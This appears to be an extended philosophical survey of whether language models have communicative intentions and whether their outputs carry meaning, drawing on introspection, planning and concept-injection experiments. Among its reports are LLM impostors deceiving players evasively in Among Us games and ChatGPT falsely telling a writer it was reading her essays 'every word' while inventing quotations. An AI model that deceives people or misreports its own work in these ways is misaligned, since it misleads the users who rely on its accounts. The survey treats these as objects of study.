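In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that some characters are also more stable than the role-play account suggests. Post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. In one study, researchers had three models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity varied mainly with how assistant-like the role was, with roles such as teacher and librarian at one end and roles such as ghost and demon at the other.

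Beckmann and Butlin then tried changing the character without changing the text. They gave an open model, Qwen 3 32B, a conversation in which the character had drifted towards claiming to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and all ten answers described it as a "ghost in the machine". They then altered the stored internal activity from its earlier replies, pushing it towards the assistant end. When they asked again, all ten answers described it as a language model. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the character depends partly on internal states carried over from earlier replies, not only on the words already written.

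In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says he thinks we talk to something other than the network or the hardware. He says it has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. This largely avoids the complaint that interpretivism is too generous, but it leaves open whether a chatbot really intends anything.

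According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the network because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one set of beliefs and desires. He also rejects the hardware, because computers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive parts of one conversation, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. He settles on the thread, which is roughly the series of runs that carry on one conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through. He compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which exists on machines around the world but is still something we can put things in.

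*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) objects that this view focuses on the machinery and leaves out experience. The objection matters here only if having intentions requires having experiences, and Grice's definition does not include that requirement.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects the computation of one word to that of the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. In the model Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier ones. This is a good answer to Birch, but the number of links alone does not show that they carry anything like an intention.

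The same point is also a problem for Chalmers, because a new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to process the transcript again to build its own. If one model is halfway through a line of verse it was going to end with "rabbit" when another takes over, the second may choose a different ending. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains one mind after another, if it contains any. They also take seriously the view that a complete change of character produces a new mind, even though the new character can still use everything stored under the old one.

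An agent that emails a hotel to book a room may be switched to a different model before the clerk replies. The switch could end the agent's plan if it exists only in the first network's internal activity, but if the agent has written the plan down, the next model can carry on, as a colleague can take over a booking from someone who has gone home. The colleague has to form her own intention to get the room, so the request can continue even though no single person intended it throughout.

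## What have experiments on models found?

Researchers can test parts of the question of whether an agent that emails a hotel intends the clerk to recognise its request, though no single experiment could answer it. A person who tells someone something usually has a rough plan for the words, an informative intention and a communicative intention. A system could have some of these without the others. It could plan its words without regard to any hearer, or try to change what a hearer believes while hiding the attempt. The best evidence so far is about whether models plan their words.

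### Planning ahead

A language model can plan ahead even though it produces one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Changing the representation changed the whole line, which shows that it was guiding the model's choice of words rather than just predicting it.

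Post-trained models also settle on a topic early. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next token as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is near zero when a model is almost sure what comes next. Given an open-ended prompt, post-trained models had largely narrowed down their topic before producing a single token, while models trained only to continue text had not. The experimenters then prefilled some replies, which means they inserted text as though the model had written it. When the prefill was about a different topic, the model became less certain how to continue.

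Five post-trained models also continued their own answers with more certainty than they continued each other's answers to the same questions. A plan could explain this, but Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to a simpler mechanism. The network tracks how unlikely each incoming token was according to its own earlier predictions, and a surprising token makes it less certain about the next. This doesn't require a plan, just as people can be surprised by someone else's sentence without having planned it.

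The rhymes are better evidence, because when the experimenters changed the plan, the words changed too. The results also bear on Stone and Stojnić's doubt that a system trained on ratings can commit to anything. Although the commitment lasts only one line, the model settles on a word and then chooses other words to suit it.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

People usually know whether they meant a word they have just said, but in one test many speakers accepted a word that a computer had swapped for their own. Lindsey (2026) ran a comparable test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

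In an experiment by Lindsey, a model reads a sentence and has to reply with the first word that comes to mind. Lindsey prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks the model whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

This answer alone shows little, because the model could reread the sentence, work out what it would probably have said, and notice that "bread" is an odd reply, as could anyone reading the transcript. To test whether the model also consults what it had been about to say, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a concept's activity pattern to the model's internal state while it runs. The pattern for "bread" is the network's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread", minus its average activity for other words.

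Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same text, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model more often answered that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

The full experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had three checks:

- Injecting the pattern for some other random word did not have the same effect, so the pattern had to match the prefilled word.
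- Injecting the right pattern after the prefilled word, during the question, did not have a similar effect either.
- Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection had not simply stopped it from reading the text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 changed their answers most often, though many of the other Claude models sometimes did too. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the pattern slightly past the middle of the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation.

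The check on timing is the most informative. If the injection had only made the model favour the word "bread", injecting the pattern during the question should have worked too. The model's answer must therefore depend on its internal state before the word appeared. That state may not have been an intention, however. The pattern may have made "bread" seem to belong with the sentence, so that the model judged it a natural thing to say. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be drawing on anything from the raw text to a representation of its planned reply. The scoring was also generous, because a model that claimed the word and then took the claim back still counted as accepting it.

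The experimenter supplied the word, so the injected state did not produce it. The experiment shows something about how a model decides which words to claim as its own, and the couplet shows that a plan can produce words. Neither shows a model recognising a plan that actually produced what it said.

Models also disown text for reasons unrelated to plans. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a model that suspected tampering because some spaces were missing after punctuation marks, although it thought the content was something it might have said. A careful reader could have noticed the same missing spaces.

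### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a more direct test, in which researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it notices one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials. Injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

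Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% of trials. Of its wrong answers, 75% were "apple". Its right answers tended to come later in the reply than its wrong ones. When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, it detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer.

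Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was. It then guesses, and is right mainly when the continuing injection pushes it to talk about the injected concept. Suggestibility may also explain some of the detections. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often, so suggestibility does not explain all of the detections.

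Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that noticing a thought and naming it depend on largely different parts of another open model, Gemma 3 27B. They also found that the ability to notice comes from post-training. After training on text prediction alone, the model claimed to notice a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a different model whose training stages are public, the ability appeared when developers began training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

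Post-training may also hide models' ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity pattern behind Gemma's refusals, the model detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. They suggest that training models to refuse also trains them to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot's denial that it has intentions is weak evidence that it has none.

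*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that more information about the concept survives. The researchers injected one of nine concepts into a smaller Qwen model during an earlier exchange, then stopped the injection and asked about the concept. They read the model's answer from a layer near the end, before the final layers weakened it. Given a list of the nine concepts, the model correctly identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about a concept can persist in a model without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

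These findings weaken the "bread" experiment less than they might seem to, because a model can disown a word just by detecting that it doesn't match what it had in mind, without being able to name what that was. People can likewise recognise a name they could not have recalled. In Opus 4.1, naming and matching also depended on different layers. But the findings are a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of why it said something, since a model that reports "apple" or invents a reason for "bread" is giving a plausible answer in place of information it lacks.

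### Would it say so if the hearer already knew?

A model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" without intending any effect on a reader. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test whether an agent intends an effect on somebody by asking what it would do if that effect were already guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

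Their formal definition compares the agent's actual policy, π, with an alternative, π′. Let U be the value of the result to the agent. Leaving aside some details about chance, the agent intends an outcome o if, for some alternative,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with o guaranteed].

The alternative would be at least as good if it also brought about o. If it would take several outcomes together to make the alternative as good, the agent intends all of them. A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough.

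Suppose an agent can tell a guest that the last train has gone. It assigns a value of 1 to the guest knowing this, and subtracts a small amount, c, for speaking.

| | The guest does not know | The guest already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Say nothing | 0 | 1 |

If the guest does not know, the agent does better by telling him. If he is guaranteed to know anyway, silence is at least as good, because 1 − c ≤ 1. The agent therefore intends him to know. Suppose a different agent gets 1 for producing the sentence, whatever the guest knows. Telling him is worth 1 − c and silence is worth 0 in both cases, so this agent does not intend him to know, even though it says the same thing.

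Researchers usually don't know what a language model values, if it values anything, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural test, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test matches their definition of intention if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its circumstances change, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful.

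In one conversation, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user also wrote that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. This is much like the case of the train, since the model stopped giving advice that had already served its purpose.

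In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple, which shows that it was not reacting to just any fruit.

The test can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More probably, it refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. The easiest way to guarantee an outcome with a chatbot is to write that it has already happened, but this also gives the model other information that can change its response.

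The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it stops heating once the room is warm, and a network that merely imitates people would pass because people leave out what the hearer already knows. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents. These conversations with GPT-4 are better as illustrations than as measurements. The evidence would be more convincing if an agent kept quiet whenever the hearer already knew, however the hearer had found out, but spoke up when the hearer wrongly claimed to know.

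### Agents with something to hide

The game *Among Us* gives players a reason to care what others believe. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, but some are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When somebody finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whether to eject someone. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with the language model Llama 3.2 playing every part. They used another model, Gemini, to sort nearly 35,000 remarks by type of speech act.

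Of all the remarks, 98% were directives, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room. Statements of fact made up 1.7% of impostors' remarks and 0.5% of crewmates'. Of the remarks that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91% were vague or evasive and 2% were false statements.

The figures for speech acts are less reliable than they look. Gemini labeled all the remarks three times, and only 41% got the same label each time. It therefore can't have called 98% of them directives on every run, because at least 94% would then have had the same label all three times. Its labels for types of deception were more consistent, with 87% the same on every run.

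Evasive remarks were more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows, which would be some evidence that they have an aim concerning the other players. But every ejection requires a meeting, so games with more ejections also give players more chances to make remarks of any kind. Evasion did not reliably help impostors win. Milkowski and Weninger attribute it to training that discourages false statements and rewards plausible and helpful ones, not to deliberate manipulation.

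### Reading what other people mean

A speaker who wants to be understood has to anticipate how the hearer will take her words. Tiehen argued that models can't represent minds at all, so it matters whether they can at least represent what someone else is trying to do.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages that ended in identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message, the sender began by saying they were proud of what they had made, and in the other, by asking for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of message using a model's internal activity just before it replied, then tested the classifier on new wordings. It was right essentially every time in all six models. A classifier based only on which words a message contained did no better than chance.

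In a harder version, the sender did not say what they wanted and mentioned only, for example, that the object was a present for their mother or was going into their portfolio. The classifier was still right 87% to 95% of the time, though here a classifier using only the words was right 65% of the time.

The models did not always act on this information. Qwen 2.5 3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted only recognition, and two of the other five models behaved similarly. When Kwon added an activity pattern based on the classifier, the 3B model gave unwanted feedback only 2% of the time. But in two Qwen models, the same change removed most of the feedback that senders had asked for. The pattern may therefore work partly by discouraging feedback in general, although Kwon found that it had little in common with a pattern fitted to feedback.

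The classifier worked almost perfectly on two networks trained only to continue text. This counts against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because it suggests that a network can learn something about communicative intents from text alone. The counterexample is modest, since the senders in that test had more or less said what they wanted.

Choosing the right interpretation of an indirect question seems to be harder. In an example from *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a timid house guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest is probably asking the host to close the window, but elsewhere it could be an offer to turn on the heater. On 400 difficult questions of this kind, people chose the agreed interpretation 88% of the time, while most of the twelve models scored around 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the detailed results, with 67%, though the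 paper's summary reports 76% for GPT-4o.

Some of the models' mistakes were uncharitable interpretations. When an older sibling asked a younger one struggling with heavy groceries whether they needed help, a model took the question to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

The comparison favours people, because Arai and Ren kept a question only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer. They also chose some of the difficult questions because models and people had disagreed about them. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The result is good evidence that those models sometimes misread people, but not that they couldn't represent intentions.

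### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that this sentence could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with asserting the first. If a model understands the problem, it should accept the sentence when the speaker isn't asserting it, such as when reading aloud.

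In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like people, the models judged that these sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than contradictions. The models then judged a case where a pupil called Robin reads the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and adds the second half herself. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the same change of setting changed acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting something, not only to her words.

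Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. In one well-known theory, a listener who hears an utterance u judges how likely it is that the speaker is in situation s by the rule

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation would be to say u. A listener who follows this rule should consider only situations in which she would expect someone to say u.

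The experimenters described twelve situations that Robin might be in. They asked each model what she would say in each one and, separately, which of them she might be in if she had said the odd sentence. The answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but still doesn't believe it, like a visitor who has seen the inspection results for a glass walkway and is still afraid it will break. Most models did not expect her to say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet many accepted this situation as an explanation when told she had said it. Such mismatches became more common when models reasoned in writing. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time.

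Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Many of the models probably did judge these examples that way, but the mismatches are weaker evidence of this than the references to Moore. Robin's strange remark must have some explanation, so a listener may reasonably consider one that would have seemed too unlikely before Robin spoke. Someone who had studied philosophy might also recall the rule instead of working it out, and would still follow it in her own assertions. The questions were only about Robin, so the results don't show whether models treat their own assertions as requiring belief.

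### Wanting to be recognised

None of these experiments tests whether a model intends its audience to recognise what it is trying to do. In the banana game, GPT-4 could succeed without the user realising that it wanted them to say a particular word. An impostor in *Among Us* does better if nobody realises what its remarks are for. Kwon's models had to work out what a sender wanted, which a hearer can do well without trying to communicate anything.

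Ward and colleagues' definition of intention could be used to test whether an agent intends its request to be recognised. On their account, an agent intends the steps it needs to reach its goal as well as the goal itself, and would skip any step that was already guaranteed. For example, an agent might want a quiet room from a clerk who will provide one only if he realises that the agent is asking for it. In one version of the test, the clerk knows nothing about the request, and in the other, a colleague has already told him what the agent will ask for, and the agent knows this. If the agent intends to be recognised, it should put less effort in the second version into making clear that its message is a request, whereas an agent that writes "I would like to request" purely from habit would write it in both.

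An agent could still pass by imitating how people write to someone who expects a request. To rule this out, researchers would have to look inside the network, as they did with the couplet. They would have to show that the agent represents how the clerk will understand the message before it starts the email, and that changing this representation changes what it writes. The planning experiments involved rhymes, topics and single words, which a model could plan without representing a hearer.

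## Do a model's words mean anything if no one intended them?

Whatever chatbots do or don't intend, people understand their sentences without difficulty, and Stone and Stojnić turn this into a puzzle. Each of these claims has something going for it, but they can't all be true:

1. Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
2. Chatbots' sentences are meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
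3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The puzzle is about sentence meaning, or what the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" mean when Claude outputs them, whether or not Claude means anything by them.

Philosophers have defended the claim that meaning requires intentions, even for established words like those a chatbot uses, because spelling alone doesn't determine which word somebody has used. "Racket" is two words, one for a piece of sports equipment and one for a noise. The philosopher David Kaplan held that someone who writes "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" has used whichever word she intended. Saul Kripke took a similar view of names. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when he calls the animal, because he doesn't intend to use the name as other people do.

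Cappelen and Dever avoid the puzzle by holding that ChatGPT has communicative intentions. Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of the puzzle's other claims.

### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the claim that chatbots' sentences are meaningful. They start with a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes the thing in the window is a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though the most sensible interpretation is different.

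Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we would probably assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, we may assume that Sita was wearing them. Maya could even have been wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a chatbot produces these sentences without intending anything, it has not said who was wearing whose glasses.

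Some words also need a standard of comparison. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres if the comparison is with boys of his age, and false if it is with people in general. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the average height of five-year-old boys "according to ChatGPT", an awkward source for a paper with their conclusion, though they have an explanation of how its output can be useful.)

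These cases show at most that some words need an intention to settle their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that all words do. Marks and sounds get their meaning from a community's conventions, which could have been different. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English, but she could be talking about a car if she is speaking British English. Her intention determines which conventions apply. Since any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, they think every use of a word needs an intention to connect it to one of them.

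Communicative intentions don't have to be elaborate. Sita has one if her concept of the flying mammal leads her to say "bat", and a child who has never thought about conventions can meet this condition. But speakers can't mean whatever they like. In Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" to refer to the trunk of a car if she has no reason to expect her audience to understand.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these modest intentions, partly because developers train them to predict tokens. Readers therefore give the output what they call an ersatz meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A passer-by might do the same if an ant's track in the sand spelled out a sentence about a bat. When a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that interpretation makes the answer relevant.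 Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that this interpretation is useful, but that no interpretation of the output is correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases show that something has to select a meaning, but not that only an intention can do it. They themselves say that the meaning of a model's sentence about somebody being tall is indeterminate unless the output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. But most of what chatbots write responds to a prompt. If a user's question can settle what "tall" means, it is hard to see why a question about flying mammals can't settle what "bat" means.

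Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever of its meanings applies, but this is true only of the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented a word such as "bank" by one fixed list of numbers, whether the text was about rivers or money. Current models start from a fixed list but repeatedly adjust it according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite research on the older model BERT as evidence that language models distinguish subtle differences in word meaning in this way. So a model can be in a different internal state when it writes about the animal, and this state can lead it to write "bat". That comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They would reply that the numbers could be interpreted in countless ways, but one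 could say the same about the firing of neurons.

### Playing along

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbots' output is literally meaningless, but thinks people who treat it as meaningful are playing a game of make-believe rather than being deluded. In the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory, a prop is something that makes it appropriate to imagine certain things in a game. An actor could use a banana as Brutus's dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Mallory suggests that a chatbot's output is likewise a prop, and that its users imagine a character is speaking to them.

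Mallory reinterprets the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. If she had really believed the computer was a person, we might expect her to have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory argues that she was probably like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot to help us find the town. A pocket calculator has no intentions either, but a person who uses it to add treats the marks on its screen as numerals. If she turns it upside down to spell words, she treats the same marks as letters. On Mallory's view, what the marks mean depends on which game of make-believe she is playing.

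The idea that users are pretending fits ELIZA and chatbot companions well, but it fits less well when someone asks a phone what time a film starts and then goes to the cinema. That person doesn't seem to be pretending, though Mallory could say that people can imagine things without noticing. Mallory grants that someone who argues with a bot online, believing it to be a person, is mistaken rather than pretending.

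Mallory's main argument is that widespread make-believe is more plausible than mass delusion. But we only have to choose between them if the output is meaningless. If the sentence about the film is meaningful in the ordinary way, a person can understand it without being deluded or pretending.

### Saying what nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić give up the claim that meaning requires communicative intentions, for people as well as chatbots. In their example, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He thinks Mary is in Room 9, and his watch shows four, so he points at the room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although he intended neither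 that patient nor that time.

In another example, the doctor texts the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message he intended for his child. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse she only imagined that the message meant something.

In each of these examples the doctor was trying to tell somebody something, so they show that a sentence can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but not that it can mean something when nobody intended anything. Slips of the tongue are closer to what Stone and Stojnić need. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. Her answer is meaningful but false, and she loses the point even though she never intended to use the word "rats".

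Stone and Stojnić explain such cases by the competition between words in a speaker's mind. They hold that she has used the word this process selected, even if she wanted another. It is that word because of a chain of earlier uses that goes back to the people who coined it.

This also explains the judgement that Sita said something false about the cricket bat. She was thinking of an animal, so she selected the word for the animal. Her case fits both theories, while the contestant's slip favours Stone and Stojnić. Their opponents could still say that the contestant intended to speak English, even if she didn't intend to say "rats".

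Stone and Stojnić think models select words in a similar enough way. During training, "racket" sometimes appears near "tennis" and "serve" and sometimes near "din" and "banging", so the model learns to represent the two uses differently. Its words then have their ordinary meanings even if it is not trying to follow any convention. Similarly, a chess program's output counts as moves in a game even if the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

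Pronouns are harder for this theory, because you can't look up who "she" refers to in a dictionary. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine this. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the sentence describes Liz's reaction to the tickling, and to Stanley if it compares what Phil and Liz each did to him. They argue that such rules are more than clues to the speaker's intention, because they hold even when the result is nonsense. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to think that the writer has used "her" for Reagan by mistake, although the sentence would make better sense if "her" meant Thatcher.

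That is good evidence that grammar limits what a pronoun can refer to, but it doesn't show whether Liz was reacting to Phil or copying him. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between two structures, each of which determines who "him" refers to. But something must still determine which structure a chatbot has produced. The same difficulty arises with the red glasses.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics' complaints about chatbots depend on the output being meaningful. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines that weren't in them. Stone and Stojnić say it had not retrieved her essays. They argue that we have to accept that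 ChatGPT made a claim about reading and presented the quotations as hers before we can call the claim false and the quotations invented.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the reply would be false if a person had written it, and that it was likely to mislead Guinzburg. Stone and Stojnić concede that critics could talk this way, but they find it cumbersome, which counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view without refuting it. Still, ordinary criticism of chatbots is easy to understand if their sentences have their usual meanings. Stone and Stojnić stress that calling a sentence meaningful does not praise the system that produced it.

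### Borrowed words

People often talk about things they have never come across. In an example from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano. Even though her only belief about him is false, she can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can get names in the same way, since the words in their training text also have a history of being used for particular things. This would answer the octopus argument as far as reference is concerned, because a model would not need to have come across a coconut to refer to one.

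But the man with the aardvark also got his name from other people, so getting a name from others can't be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any further intention a speaker needs must be minimal, roughly an intention to speak as the community does. They say they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat Sita was talking about.

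Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of a speaker's intention, because developers build models to use words just as people used them in the training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that models don't use words in just the same way as the people in that text, who might, for example, be describing a beach ball in front of them or apologising. This is a better objection to Koch's wording than to his idea, because for "Peano" to go on referring to Peano, the model needs to preserve only what the name refers to, not everything people do with it.

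*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* goes further and argues that training breaks the connection altogether. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what the books claim. But such a count preserves almost nothing of the books, whereas a model retains much of what people have written about Peano and connects it with his name.

Sometimes the relevant source is a record the model copies from, rather than its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. They argue that if a name refers to whatever mainly shaped the model's representation of it, the model might be referring to a famous boxer. But a bank's chatbot would normally copy the name from the customer's record, so the record is the better candidate for the source. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and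 son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. A message from their bank to "SAMUEL" is for one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses this example to argue that ChatGPT's words get their meaning from its designers, who built it to produce true and relevant sentences. Stone and Stojnić reply that the designers of a form letter decide what it will convey, but ChatGPT's designers don't do this for its sentences. The general aim of producing true sentences can't determine which kind of bat a sentence is about. That aim may help explain why the output counts as language at all, as a thermostat's display does when it gives the temperature.

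Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that when someone asks a model to draft an email, there is a communicative intention behind the email, though not necessarily in the model. If the user then reads the email and sends it, we can find an intention behind its sentences even if the model had none. Leighton also rejects the idea that using language requires communicative intentions. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passer-by can still treat the note as information about the weather.

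Green has a simpler argument for the same conclusion, based on Austin's distinction between uttering words and using them with a sense and reference. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb but not that it means "the dog barks". "Mbwa" still refers to dogs, so Green might say something true without knowing what it was. If dust happened to settle in the shape of those letters, it would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in arranging it. Grammar does affect what language models produce, so Green concludes that they utter real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one works for "if" and "not" as well as for names.

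In the Swahili example, Green presumably intends to utter a Swahili sentence, so the words aren't quite without an intention. Grammar alone also can't be enough to give words their meaning, because the same grammatical strings could mean different things in another language. The argument works better if we add that a model's words come from text in a particular language.

Grindrod explains this dependence on other speakers using a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people know the thing a name refers to and can add to what the community knows about it, while others only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is in the second position with Aristotle, and Grindrod thinks language models are in that position with every name. Evans also required speakers to intend to join a particular practice of using a name, mainly to deal with names that several things share. Grindrod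 drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle which thing a name refers to.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory, on which a word has its meaning if its past usefulness helps to explain why it has appeared again. The ant's track fails this test, but Grindrod argues that a language model's words pass because the model has learned from the patterns that useful words form in text.

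Grindrod concludes that communicative intentions may be one way for words to get meaning, and that language models' words get it in another way. This lets us accept much of what Kaplan and Kripke said about people. It also means that a sentence could have two meanings at once, if the two ways give different results. The doctor's "she" might refer both to Mary, whom he had in mind, and to Jane, whose room he was pointing at.

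### A new name for Robespierre

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald discuss the view that a language model is a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. On this view, the model's output has meaning only because people wrote meaningful text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful in this way, although the photocopier intends nothing. Inheritance explains the meaning of copied text better than that of new text, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even entirely new sentences can derive their meaning from the text a model learned from.

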